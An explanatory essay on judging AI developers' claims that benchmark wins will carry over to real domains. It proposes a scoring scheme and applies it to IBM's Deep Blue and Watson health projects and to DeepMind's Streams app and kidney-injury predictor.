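# How reliable are AI labs' claims that benchmark success will transfer to real domains

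## Writing a transfer claim down so that it can be scored

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a score, such as a chess match against a champion, a television quiz, a medical licensing exam, or a set of X-rays with known diagnoses. When a system does well, its developer often adds that the success will carry over to some useful activity, such as treating cancer or designing drugs. That statement is a transfer claim, and the activity is its target domain. IBM made transfer claims about medicine after its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and DeepMind made them about science after its AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

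To find out how far such claims deserve belief, someone has to go back to old ones and mark them right or wrong, and the wording often makes that impossible. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, ran into the same trouble with forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Anyone can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Nobody can settle a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, because the forecasters never defined one. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that outplays people at chess would do. (IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the forecast still has no verdict.)

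### The five parts of a claim

The cure is dull. Before looking at what happened, write down five things:

1. Who makes the claim, and in which document.
2. What the system did on the benchmark.
3. What supposedly carries over.
4. The target domain, as narrowly as the wording allows.
5. The date by which success should come, and the measure that would show it.

It matters which document a claim is taken from, because different documents usually state the same finding with different strength. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, compared press releases from 20 British universities with the journal articles behind them. Where the research had found only a correlation, 27% of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the article did. Of the news stories that followed those inflated releases,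 82% also inflated the finding, compared with 16% of the stories that followed faithful releases. The inflated releases did not get more coverage. Headlines can also be stronger than the text below them. In *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of medical news on the website of the German physicians' journal, 65 of 137 plainly causal headlines had a text that made a weaker claim.

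Those are health studies, and AI companies may behave better or worse, but the practical rule carries over well enough. The scorer should copy the exact sentence and record who wrote or said it. A lab should be held responsible for its own press releases and its executives' interviews, but not for a newspaper's headline. If an announcement gives no date, the scorer has to supply one and label it as the scorer's own.

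### Four routes from the benchmark to the target domain

"Our technology will help doctors" can mean four different things. Hospitals may use the same system. The developer may retrain the same method on hospital data. The same organisation may build a new system that reuses little of the old one. Or none of the technology may transfer, and the benchmark win may bring only money and reputation that support other work.

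How a lab gets from a benchmark score to a later success determines how much we can learn about the score from that success. Suppose a lab wins a game, uses the publicity to hire two hundred biologists, and ends up with a good drug-design program. The win was evidence for the program only in the way a profitable year would have been, because either would have helped the lab hire.

The transfer claim with the best general support is that a method will still do well when retrained for another task. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out that training procedures and network designs that do better on benchmarks tend to produce better models on other tasks. They object that developers have since moved from comparing methods to grading finished models, and now treat a model's score as a measure of its usefulness,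 often without evidence that the two are related.

### Five delivery levels

"Delivered" also needs a precise definition, because it could mean anything from a published result to a healthier patient. The scale below runs from 0 to 4, and a claim gets the highest level whose test it passes.

| Level | What exists | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing public | Outsiders can find no result from the target domain. |
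| 1 | Result on stored data | Someone has published a result on stored cases from the target domain. |
| 2 | Field test | Someone has run the system on new cases as they arrived, where the work happens. |
| 3 | Routine use | People in the target domain use the system in ordinary work, outside any study. |
| 4 | Measured benefit in use | Someone has measured better outcomes in that use than without the system. |

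Radiologists have had a ladder of this kind since 1991. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) applied a six-level version to 173 AI products that held European certification in March 2023. The levels, from lowest to highest, are technical feasibility, diagnostic accuracy, changes in the radiologist's diagnosis, changes in treatment, patients' health, and costs to society. The paper found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of the products, evidence only on the two lowest levels for 35%, and evidence on a higher level for 31%.

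The levels on the two ladders don't correspond, because the radiologists' ladder is based on what researchers have studied and delivery levels are based on what has happened in the world. A study of whether radiologists diagnose better when they have the software is halfway up the radiologists' ladder, but it is only a level 1 result here if they were reading old scans. A product can also be on sale, or even in daily use, with nothing published about it.

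So a system can reach level 3 without ever having reached level 4. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a program from the records company Epic that many American hospitals installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had looked strong in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. It is worth knowing that a system is in routine use, but that is weak evidence that it works.

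*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) has a useful rule for mixed cases: a system is only as mature as its least mature part. A model that reads scans very well but depends on a data feed no hospital has built stays at level 1.

### What links the test to the claim

Delivery levels apply after the announcement. When the announcement is made, people have only a score and an inference from it. The Stanford guide has three questions for examining that inference: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and what evidence links the two?

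Most failures of that link are failures of construct validity or external validity. Construct validity means that a test measures the ability it is named after, so a "reasoning" test that can be passed with a good memory lacks it. External validity means that a result also holds for people, places and conditions other than those tested. If an X-ray program works only on one hospital's scanners, its score lacks external validity, even if it is accurate for those scanners.

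Salaudeen and colleagues apply their questions to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, because GPQA leaves out medicine, engineering and open-ended questions, and it is largely insufficient for a claim about general graduate-level reasoning. Support for the first claim is also slightly uncertain, because the guide says GPQA generalises to other graduate-level assessments, while *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the research paper behind the guide and by much the same team, calls that unverified.

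Reuel, a member of that team, shows in the recorded talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* how much people try to infer from a single score. Anthropic listed a GPQA score of 87% for its model Claude Opus 4.5 under the label "graduate-level reasoning". From that same score, a developer may want to know whether the label is right, a scientist whether the model can write a research paper, and a pupil whether it can help with homework.

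A transfer claim requires even more inference, because the test and the target domain call on different abilities. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of inferring skill at medical diagnosis from a GPQA score. For that inference to hold, the score has to reflect scientific reasoning, which is already doubtful. Scientific reasoning then has to share its main components with medical reasoning, and medical reasoning has to produce correct diagnoses. Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence, and more evidence is needed when the test and the domain are further apart.

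A lab does not need a theory of what a score measures, though, if the score reliably predicts results in the target domain. If accuracy on mathematical olympiad problems predicts accuracy in university linear algebra, it is a valid guide to linear algebra, even if psychologists never agree on what "mathematical reasoning" is. A lab could settle much of the argument by publishing such a correlation.

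Few benchmark designers come close to stating a transfer claim that can be scored. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% came with a comparison to a more realistic setting. 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to measure, but this includes cases where the designers had only suggested that their test captured users' intentions better. Small design choices can also limit what a score shows. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high mark on one is weak evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers.

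### Counting patients and counting claims

Medical claims usually come with two figures, sensitivity and specificity. Take 100 patients, of whom 10 have a disease and 90 don't. A test that catches 8 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 80%. If it correctly clears 81 of the 90 healthy patients, its specificity is 90%. (The Epic program, which missed 67% of cases, had a sensitivity of 33%.)

More than half of the test's alarms are false, even though both figures sound good. It raises 17 alarms, 8 for sick patients and 9 for healthy ones. If the developer had tried the same software on a stored set of 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, a convenient mix for research, sensitivity and specificity would be the same, but the test would raise 40 true alarms and only 5 false ones. Without any cheating by the developer, a doctor who trusted that benchmark report would expect nearly nine in ten alarms to be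 real, and on the ward would find that fewer than half were.

A base rate is the share of similar past claims that were delivered. The past claims chosen as similar enough to count are the reference class, and that choice can change the result a lot. Of all 173 radiology products, 31% had evidence above the two lowest levels, but among the 85 that had already been on the market in the 2020 review, the share was 43%. Someone judging a brand-new product would want to consider which group it belongs to, though it probably doesn't quite fit either.

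A collection of examples isn't enough to score a transfer claim. Muehlhauser noticed that people who believe in long-range forecasting list forecasts that came true, while skeptics list embarrassing failures. Mondal and Bhardwaj collect 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law to show that good benchmark results can accompany poor usefulness. The cases help explain how things go wrong, but they can't show how often, because the collection excluded cases that went well.

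### An invented announcement, read twice

Suppose that in March 2020 a fictional company called Marlow Labs builds a program that wins the world bridge championship. The company headlines its press release "Bridge champion AI to transform emergency care". Further down, it writes, "The methods behind our program could one day help hospitals decide which patients to see first."

By the end of 2025, Marlow has retrained the method on 60,000 stored records from one hospital and published the result. Two other hospitals have run the retrained program on arriving patients for six months without showing its output to staff. It ranked the patients about as well as experienced nurses did, but no hospital uses it in practice.

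| Part | The hedged sentence | The headline |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Marlow Labs, body of press release | Marlow Labs, headline of press release |
| What the system did | Won a bridge championship | Won a bridge championship |
| What carries over | The method, retrained | The champion program itself |
| Target domain | Ordering patients in emergency departments | Emergency care as a whole |
| Date and measure | None given; scorer adds end of 2025 and level 2 | None given; scorer adds end of 2025 and level 4 |
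| Level reached | 2 | 2 |
| Verdict | Delivered | Not delivered |

The two columns show the same level reached and differ only in what was promised. Taken literally, the hedged sentence cannot fail, because "one day" has no deadline. The scorer has to replace it with the closest claim that could turn out false, which here is that a field test would show the program doing the job. "Transform" would require measured benefit in more than a couple of hospitals. The headline is also wrong about the route, because the program in the hospitals is a retrained relative of the one that won at bridge.

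Marlow's readers probably took away something closer to the headline than to the hedge "could one day", though Marlow could cite the hedge in its defence. Psychology offers decent evidence for this. In *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), people saw how long a set of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours. They said that a battery "can" last 3.5 hours, the rare best case, yet people took statements with "can" to describe something probable. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reviews similar results for "possible", which speakers use for outcomes with a 5 to 10% chance and listeners may take to mean about 50%. In that paper's own experiments, people who could choose their own words mostly predicted the middling outcome instead, so the effect seems to be specific to certain words, including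 "can" and "possible". "Could one day" seems similar, though these experiments dealt with batteries and shrinking jeans, not press releases.

If readers take "could" to mean about a 50% chance, a lab might say it about ten projects, honestly mean a 10% chance each time, and deliver one when its audience expected five. Scoring only the hedges would make almost every lab look reliable, while scoring only the headlines would penalize careful labs for their publicity departments' exaggerations. It is fairer to record the level promised and the level reached separately, and to quote the words the scorer took as the promise.

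## Checking the record: IBM after Deep Blue and Watson

IBM won two famous contests fourteen years apart and made transfer claims after each. Both sets of claims are old enough to mark.

### Deep Blue's announced uses

Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Two months later, Down To Earth's *Deeper Blue's next move* (1997) reported that the same technology would model and test new drugs, cutting average drug development time from 12 years to about six. Riken, a Japanese research laboratory, had ordered a machine for March 1999, and its first tasks would include work on cures for common cancers. IBM said the new computing power would be available in two years. The source of the six-year figure is less clear, and could be either IBM or the reporter.

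The figure was wrong, whoever supplied it, because a new drug still usually takes a decade or more. The speed-up in the report applied to only one step, simulating molecules. Drug companies needed a month or two to compute a nanosecond of interaction among 1,000 atoms, and the new machine would handle a million atoms in a day. IBM could have delivered that speed-up and still missed the target by years, because most of the development time is spent on laboratory work and trials in patients, which a faster computer does not shorten much.

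The other announced uses did better. Within a year of the match, Bartholomew, Greengard and colleagues listed data mining (searching large databases for patterns), weather forecasting and financial risk in a business magazine. Companies did use IBM's parallel computers, which split a job among many processors, for such work. But Deep Blue was one of those computers, an RS/6000 SP to which IBM had added custom chess chips and chess software, so if anything the technology had transferred from business to chess. Similar machines were running at more than 2,800 sites, too many to be the result of a chess match a few months earlier.

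IBM retired Deep Blue to the Smithsonian museum and set up a Deep Computing Institute in 1999. According to *Deep Blue Goes Far and Wide* (1999), IBM committed more than 120 scientists and technologists in eight laboratories to the institute, whose first projects included staff scheduling for airlines and weather modelling. Dataquest's *Algorithms and parallel processing Daring To Think Deep*, an account of the institute's thinking, reports that airline scheduling problems that had taken hours on a mainframe now took minutes on a laptop, largely because of better algorithms. Chess seems to have given the institute enthusiasm and a name, but to have contributed little to these scheduling algorithms.

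*Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, credits the computer with helping the pharmaceutical industry develop new drugs but does not name any of them.

### How Watson answered a question

IBM had some evidence that Watson's abilities would transfer before it made any promises on television. *Jeopardy!* contestants hear a clue, race to press a buzzer, and lose money if they answer wrongly. A machine therefore needs both an answer and a good estimate of whether the answer is right. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how IBM's team built such a machine.

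Given the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country," Watson first identified the type of answer required, here a country. It had no internet connection during play, so it searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books, and pulled out several hundred possible answers. A quick check reduced these to about 100. Watson then searched again with each remaining candidate added to the query, to collect passages that might support it.

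More than 50 scoring programs then graded the evidence. Some counted the words a passage shared with the clue, while others compared grammar, dates or geography. They were useful because they failed in different ways. For example, one clue asked who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and Watson retrieved the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counts matching words can hardly separate Ford from Nixon, because the sentence contains both names, but one that compares grammar can, because Nixon is the object of the verb "pardoned."

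Finally, Watson merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and a statistical model combined all the scores to rank the answers and give each a confidence. IBM had fitted this model on old clues with known answers to set the weight of each scoring program. For the Chile clue, simple search scores favoured Bolivia because newspapers often wrote about a border dispute between the two countries, but geography and the supporting passages put Argentina ahead. Watson buzzed if the top answer's confidence was high enough.

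On a single processor this took two hours per clue, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds. By 2010, Watson was right about 85% of the time when it answered only the 70% of clues it was most confident about. Past human winners were typically right on 85 to 95% of the clues they answered, but they answered only 40 to 50% of the board. These tests used thousands of unseen clues and are much better evidence of ability than the broadcast match. Ferrucci and colleagues warn that a few games are too small a sample to measure how well a system answers questions.

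IBM also tested the system on another benchmark, a set of plainer factual questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running research competition. In 2008, the unadapted *Jeopardy!* system answered about 35% of these correctly. After IBM spent a few weeks adding components and refitting the ranking model on TREC questions, it got more than 60%, while two older systems designed for TREC scored below 50%. When IBM repeated the test in 2010, adaptation raised the score from 51% to 67%.

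This is good evidence that the method could be retrained, and it is more than many labs offer, but it doesn't show that the method would work in medicine. TREC and *Jeopardy!* both ask for facts that somebody has already written down, and both have answer keys that can be used to fit the ranking model. The best treatment for a particular cancer patient may not be written down anywhere, and there is no answer key for it. Hospitals also have to treat their hardest cases, while a quiz contestant can stay silent on the hardest 30% of clues.

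### The promises of February 2011

*What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), a New York Times retrospective, opens with an advertisement IBM ran the day after Watson's *Jeopardy!* match. In it, IBM said it was exploring ways to apply Watson to "the rich, varied language of health care, finance, law and academia." That claim is nearly impossible to fail, because IBM committed only to exploring.

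IBM's health announcement the same day was bolder. IBM said it would work with Nuance, a speech-recognition company, to turn Watson into a medical product, and the partners expected the "first commercial offerings" in 18 to 24 months, or by February 2013 at the latest. This is the claim to score because it names a field and a date, and outsiders can check whether a product is on sale.

David Ferrucci, the scientist who led the Watson team, was less confident. According to Lohr, he warned colleagues inside IBM to be careful about what they promised. The team had engineered Watson to spot word patterns and predict correct answers for a trivia game, and Ferrucci did not think it was ready for general commercial use. In hindsight, Ferrucci, who knew the most about how the system worked, made the best forecast of anyone at IBM, but he made it internally while the public heard the company's advertising.

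*How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) reports that the projects IBM announced that first day produced no commercial products. One was a tool to help doctors diagnose patients. Ajay Royyuru, IBM's vice president for health care research, told Strickland that the company didn't bring it to market because there was no business case, since experts already diagnose fairly well and software would not displace them. He may be right, although a 2015 report from the US National Academies presented better diagnosis as an urgent public need. Either way, IBM could have asked whether anyone would pay for the tool before it gave a date.

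In February 2013, almost exactly on the deadline, IBM announced commercial Watson products with the insurer WellPoint and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, including one that helped WellPoint review requests for treatment. The products were not what IBM and Nuance had described, and were far from what viewers of the match probably imagined, though a generous scorer could count them as a commercial offering delivered on time.

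### MD Anderson

Cancer became the main test. Doctors at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a tool named Oncology Expert Advisor. It was supposed to read a patient's records, compare them with guidelines and published studies, and suggest treatments.

The trouble started with the patient records, where notes had gaps, put events in the wrong order, or used wording that only a colleague would understand. In a 2018 paper that Strickland cites, the MD Anderson team reported that the tool extracted clear facts, such as the diagnosis, with 90 to 96% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 63 to 65% for information that depended on time, such as when a patient had received each therapy. This weakness was serious because a leukemia specialist choosing the next drug needs to know which drugs the patient has already had and in what order.

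MD Anderson tested the tool in its leukemia department, which puts the project at level 2, a field test, but the tool never became a product. A University of Texas audit put the spending at $62.1 million, after which the center shelved the project. The auditors examined contracts and payments and expressly gave no opinion on whether the system worked, although people often cite the audit as proof that Watson failed. The extraction figures are better evidence of how well it worked.

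### Watson for Oncology

The New York project got much further. Specialists at Sloan Kettering began working with IBM in 2012, and the resulting product, Watson for Oncology, went on sale in 2015. A doctor entered a patient's details and received a list of possible treatments with supporting literature.

The original hope was that Watson would learn from the medical literature and from real patients' records, including their outcomes, and would find patterns that no doctor had noticed. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which republished a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, says Watson's recommendations were instead "based exclusively on training by human overseers". According to a 2018 news report copied by Low (2018), Sloan Kettering's doctors ranked the features of a case that mattered and the studies behind each therapy.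 They then compared Watson's output with their own judgment on test cases and helped the engineers tune the software until the two agreed. Sloan Kettering did not use the product on its own patients.

The method that won *Jeopardy!* supplied less of the medical judgment than the Watson name suggested. The quiz tested facts about the world, such as that Chile's longest border is with Argentina, while in oncology the doctors at one hospital decided which answers counted as correct.

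Mark Kris, the lung cancer specialist who led the work at Sloan Kettering, gave Strickland an example of why the original plan failed. In 2018 the US drug regulator approved a drug for any tumour with a certain genetic mutation, based on dramatic results in 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Specialists concluded from those four that every lung cancer patient should be tested for the mutation. Watson relied on statistics about the main results of studies, so four patients were too few to change its advice, and the doctors had to invent cases to train it.

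This failure was particularly awkward because the product's backers had hoped to shorten the time new research takes to influence treatment, according to a statement quoted by Science-Based Medicine. In practice, the software depended on doctors reading the new research first.

Ari Caroline, who took part in Sloan Kettering's first meeting with IBM, recalled in an Aventine podcast that the hospital had not expected Watson to be ready to use. It had proposed a research collaboration, but IBM wanted a product.

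By 2018 IBM was claiming that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology and that it had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients (Best Practice AI, *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised*). Even if "supported" is a loose word, that is routine use, level 3. The same year, STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. IBM disputed the criticism and, in a statement published by Healthcare Dive, pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year. IBM later discontinued the product (Advisory Board, *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?*, 2021).

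### Agreement with doctors

Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, which is how often the system's advice agreed with that of a panel of doctors. The results varied widely. Agreement was about 33% in a Danish study and 96% for lung cancer at Manipal Hospitals in India. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Jie, Zhiying and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and found overall agreement of about 82%, highest for breast cancer and lowest for stomach cancer.

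The pooled figure uses a generous definition of agreement. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and the doctors' choice counted as a match if it was in either of the first two groups. A system that lists more options as acceptable will therefore score higher, regardless of how good its first choice is.

But suppose the 96% is exactly right. Of 100 patients, 96 would get the treatment their doctors had already chosen. At most four could do better because of the software, and nobody knows whether the doctors or the software had those four right. In the Danish case, about 67 of 100 patients would get a different treatment if the doctors followed Watson. The concordance figure would be the same whether that change was a large benefit, a large harm, or mostly a reflection of an American tool's preference for drugs that Danish hospitals use less.

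Concordance is also a somewhat circular measure, because Sloan Kettering had tuned the software to agree with its own doctors. A concordance study in another country therefore largely measures how similar the local doctors are to those at Sloan Kettering. A high score is reassuring because it suggests the tool rarely recommends anything strange, but concordance is a poor measure of how good the treatment is.

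Judging Watson for Oncology by how often it agrees with local doctors even conflicts with IBM's best argument for the product, which was that it would bring expertise to places with few specialists. Kris made that argument to Fortune in 2016, when selected hospitals in India and Thailand were already using the software. If local doctors lack the expertise, a useful tool ought to disagree with them fairly often, and patients ought to do better when the doctors change their minds. A researcher could test this by comparing survival, side effects or costs in hospitals with and without the software. By 2019, Strickland could find no study showing that Watson for Oncology had benefited patients. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, said that IBM needed to produce such a study in a leading journal, and fairly quickly.

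IBM's executives pointed to other benefits, saying that the software saved doctors time and that some patients reported peace of mind. An oncologist at IBM's Watson Health division defended it on IBM's blog as a complement to a doctor, not a replacement. These are reasonable things to want from software, and a hospital might pay for them, but they are much smaller than what IBM had led people to expect, and IBM could have promised them without Watson's quiz show win.

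### Nearly fifty health projects

Cancer advice was the most visible part of a much larger programme. IEEE Spectrum, the engineering magazine that published Strickland's article, counted almost 50 health partnerships and projects that IBM had announced since the quiz show. Dark Daily, a newsletter for clinical laboratories, summarised the count as showing that most of them came to nothing.

"Most" implies only that fewer than half of the projects succeeded. Turning that into a precise success rate would be a mistake, partly because the total depends on how one counts projects. MobiHealthNews' *Roundup* lists one announcement involving fourteen cancer and genome centers, all for the same genetic analysis service, which could count as one project or fourteen. The projects were also not independent trials. Many needed Watson to read messy medical text, so a single weakness could cause many of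 them to fail.

By 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had halted or reduced their oncology projects, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted on Slashdot. In a 2012 IBM press release cited in the report, a Columbia University professor said that Watson "can help physicians improve patient outcomes." This is another claim worded with "can", which readers probably took to mean more than a possibility.

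Some projects worked, mostly narrow ones. Genetics laboratories used Watson for Genomics, which took a file of the mutations in a patient's tumour and produced a report of relevant drugs and clinical trials within minutes. IBM had promised to cut this work from weeks to minutes, and it seems to have done so. Accuracy was harder to judge. Babu Guda, a bioinformatics researcher at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, which experimented with the service, complained that there was no way to know how good the results were without published tests on real patients.

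Sugar.IQ, an app for people with diabetes, is perhaps the strongest example in IBM's favor. The device maker Medtronic built it with Watson technology, and BioSpectrum India's *IBM Watson Health showcases technology developments for diabetes* (2018) reported that it was on sale. The companies also said that people spent 36 more minutes a day in the healthy blood sugar range when they used the app than when they didn't. This is a measured outcome in real use, as level 4 requires. But the makers did the comparison themselves, and people may well use a diabetes app more in weeks when they are taking better care of themselves. It seems fair to rate Sugar.IQ at level 3, with a decent claim to level 4.

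In 2022, IBM sold most of what remained of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The business still operates under the name Merative, according to Telecare Aware. Its survival is weak evidence about Watson, because IBM built up the division by spending billions on health data and software companies that already had customers. Those companies gained a wealthy buyer from Watson's quiz-show success, which is an example of the money-and-reputation route.

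### The products that sold

Watson did better outside hospitals. By 2021, Lohr writes, the name covered a collection of software tools for automating routine work in accounting, payments, marketing, technology operations and customer service. The most popular was Watson Assistant, which businesses use to answer customers' questions automatically. IBM told Lohr that it had 40,000 Watson customers in 20 industries, more than double the number four years earlier, and that people used Watson products 140 million times a month. One large customer was Anthem, formerly WellPoint, an insurer that had helped launch Watson in medicine and was now using it to handle customer inquiries.

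Those figures come from IBM, and they cover use of the Watson brand, which had come to include a lot of software with little connection to the quiz-show machine. Still, businesses don't usually keep paying for a customer service tool that doesn't help them, and the natural language technology at the core of Watson Assistant plausibly descends from the original.

IBM's researchers had anticipated this market. In 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues listed customer support among the uses for question answering, alongside health care, security and several others, and Ferrucci's slides on the project that year included product support. The advertisement after the match left customer service out, although it is much closer to *Jeopardy!* than medicine is. A customer asks a short question, the answer is usually in a company document, and the software can pass the call to a person when its confidence is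 low.

The record is thinner for law and academia. The start-up ROSS Intelligence built a legal research tool on Watson's services, and law firms licensed it from 2016. That year, Ashok Goel's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology used Watson technology to create "Jill Watson", which answered students' routine questions in an online course. Both systems answered questions from a body of documents, as the original Watson had.

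### Scoring IBM's announcements

For each announcement, the table lists the level a reasonable reader would have thought IBM was promising, how anything carried over, and the highest level reached. Where IBM promised no level, the entry is the scorer's interpretation.

| Announced field | Level promised | Route | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Blue (1997)* | | | |
| Drug development | 4, half the time per drug | New machines by the same company | 3 for computers in drug research; no halving |
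| Data mining and finance | 3 | Commercial computer that predated the match | 3 |
| Weather forecasting | 3 | Commercial computer, new software | 2 or 3 |
| *Watson (2010–2016)* | | | |
| Diagnosis, with Nuance | 3 by February 2013 | Method retrained | 1 at most |
| Cancer advice, MD Anderson | 4 | Method retrained | 2 |
| Cancer advice, Sloan Kettering | 4 | Method retrained, with doctors supplying the judgment | 3, then discontinued |
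| Tumour genetics | 3 | New system by the same company | 3 |
| Diabetes app | 3 | New system by IBM and a partner | 3, perhaps 4 |
| Finance | 3 | New systems under the same name | 3, for routine office tasks |
| Law | 3 | Watson services in another company's product | 3 |
| Academia | 3 | Watson services in a university's program | 2 or 3 |
| Customer support | 3 | Method retrained and later rebuilt | 3 |

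In every row, someone had to retrain, rebuild or replace the champion system for the new job, and in medicine that took years longer than IBM had allowed.

The most debatable entries are the 4s under "level promised" for cancer. They are 4s because IBM sold Watson for Oncology as a way to improve patients' care, and a hospital would have struggled to justify buying software that only agreed with its doctors. IBM could object that it offered a decision-support tool, that such a tool only needs to be used routinely, and that Watson for Oncology therefore kept its promise.

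## Checking the record: DeepMind's hospital projects after AlphaGo

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was already working with a hospital when AlphaGo won its match in March 2016. It built a separate system for each hospital job and never proposed using AlphaGo itself. The hospital projects could therefore benefit from AlphaGo only through the fame it brought DeepMind and the team's experience with neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples).

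DeepMind also promised less than IBM had. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017), its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and clinical lead Dominic King said that their hospital app, Streams, was ready for "AI-powered clinical alerts", which they hoped would bring more benefits "in time". A year later, DeepMind's *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease* (2018) announced a system that "could potentially transform" the management of sight-threatening eye disease, once it had passed clinical trials and won regulatory approval. DeepMind gave no dates, whereas IBM had given itself two years at most. A deadline of the end of 2026 allows every DeepMind project more than six years.

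### Streams, the app without AI

Doctors at the Royal Free Hospital in London asked DeepMind whether AI could help patients at risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is hard to spot and can kill. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already had a formula for detecting it, based on a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The formula tends to raise false alarms for people with long-standing kidney disease, and it doesn't account for a patient's age. In 2015, DeepMind applied for ethical approval for a research project to develop a better detection method with AI.

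DeepMind then dropped the idea of using AI. According to its article *Why doesn't Streams use AI?*, the doctors' most urgent problem was getting an alert to somebody who could act on it. They carried pagers, which might go off 25 times a day, and waited their turn for shared computers. Alerts from a better formula would have run into the same problem. So DeepMind built a phone app that applied the NHS formula to blood tests and sent the alert, with the patient's other results, straight to a specialist. Adding AI research would have meant splitting a small team in two, because the company had to keep the named records used by the app apart from the anonymised ones used for research.

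As Powles and Hodson argued in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), adding AI or any other new function later would have counted as research, and DeepMind lacked the approvals for that. In July 2017, the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law by giving DeepMind 1.6 million patient records to test the app. Suleyman and King admitted that they had underestimated how complex the NHS and its data rules were.

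The app was evaluated more rigorously than most medical software is. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) compared the Royal Free with Barnet, a sister hospital without the app, before and after the launch. Specialists typically looked at an alert within 14 minutes. Care cost £2,123 less per patient, although the plausible range was £222 to £4,024 and the figure excludes the cost of the technology. Patients' kidneys were no more likely to recover. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019), a companion study of emergency admissions, also found no clear effect on recovery, but the share of cases that staff failed to recognise fell from 12.4% to 3.3%.

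The odds of a cardiac arrest at the Royal Free fell by 45% after the launch, but this change was not clearly different from the change at Barnet, the comparison hospital. Several of the researchers worked for DeepMind, which makes the disappointing results on patients' health easier to believe but is a reason to be slightly more careful with the cost saving.

When DeepMind handed its health team over to Google in 2019, it also had partnerships with the NHS trusts that run Imperial College's hospitals in London and the hospital in Taunton. Two years later Google shut down Streams without ever having added the planned AI alerts. Olsen reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that nearly all the trusts had already stopped using the app, though the Royal Free planned to continue for a while. Google wanted to concentrate on Care Studio, a tool for searching health records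 that some American hospitals were trying out.

Streams reached level 3, routine use, and arguably level 4 because of the cost saving. But it isn't evidence that AI skill transfers to hospitals, because its formula came from the NHS. If AlphaGo helped at all, it was through DeepMind's money and reputation.

### The kidney-injury predictor

Connell and colleagues had a plausible explanation for why faster alerts did not help emergency patients more. Creatinine rises only after the kidneys are injured, so even an instant alert comes late. A warning two days earlier might leave time to prevent the injury. In July 2019, DeepMind published a system designed to give such a warning.

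DeepMind had trained the system on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, a review, reports that on stored records the system predicted 55.8% of kidney injuries up to 48 hours ahead, and 90.2% of those that went on to require dialysis. *DeepMind's Latest A.I. Predicts Kidney Injuries 48 Hours in Advance* (Kahn, 2019) adds that it raised two false alarms for every correct one. For every 100 injuries, a hospital would get about 56 early warnings and 112 false alarms, and no warning for the other 44 injuries. Doctors could set the system to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more injuries or catch them later.

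Putting this predictor into Streams was the obvious next step. Suleyman and King called the two "the building blocks" of preventative care, and King told Kahn that DeepMind was talking to regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration. The US Department of Veterans Affairs announced that its Palo Alto hospitals would explore ways to bring the work into clinical use, and mentioned a clinical trial. Nobody seems to have published a field test since.

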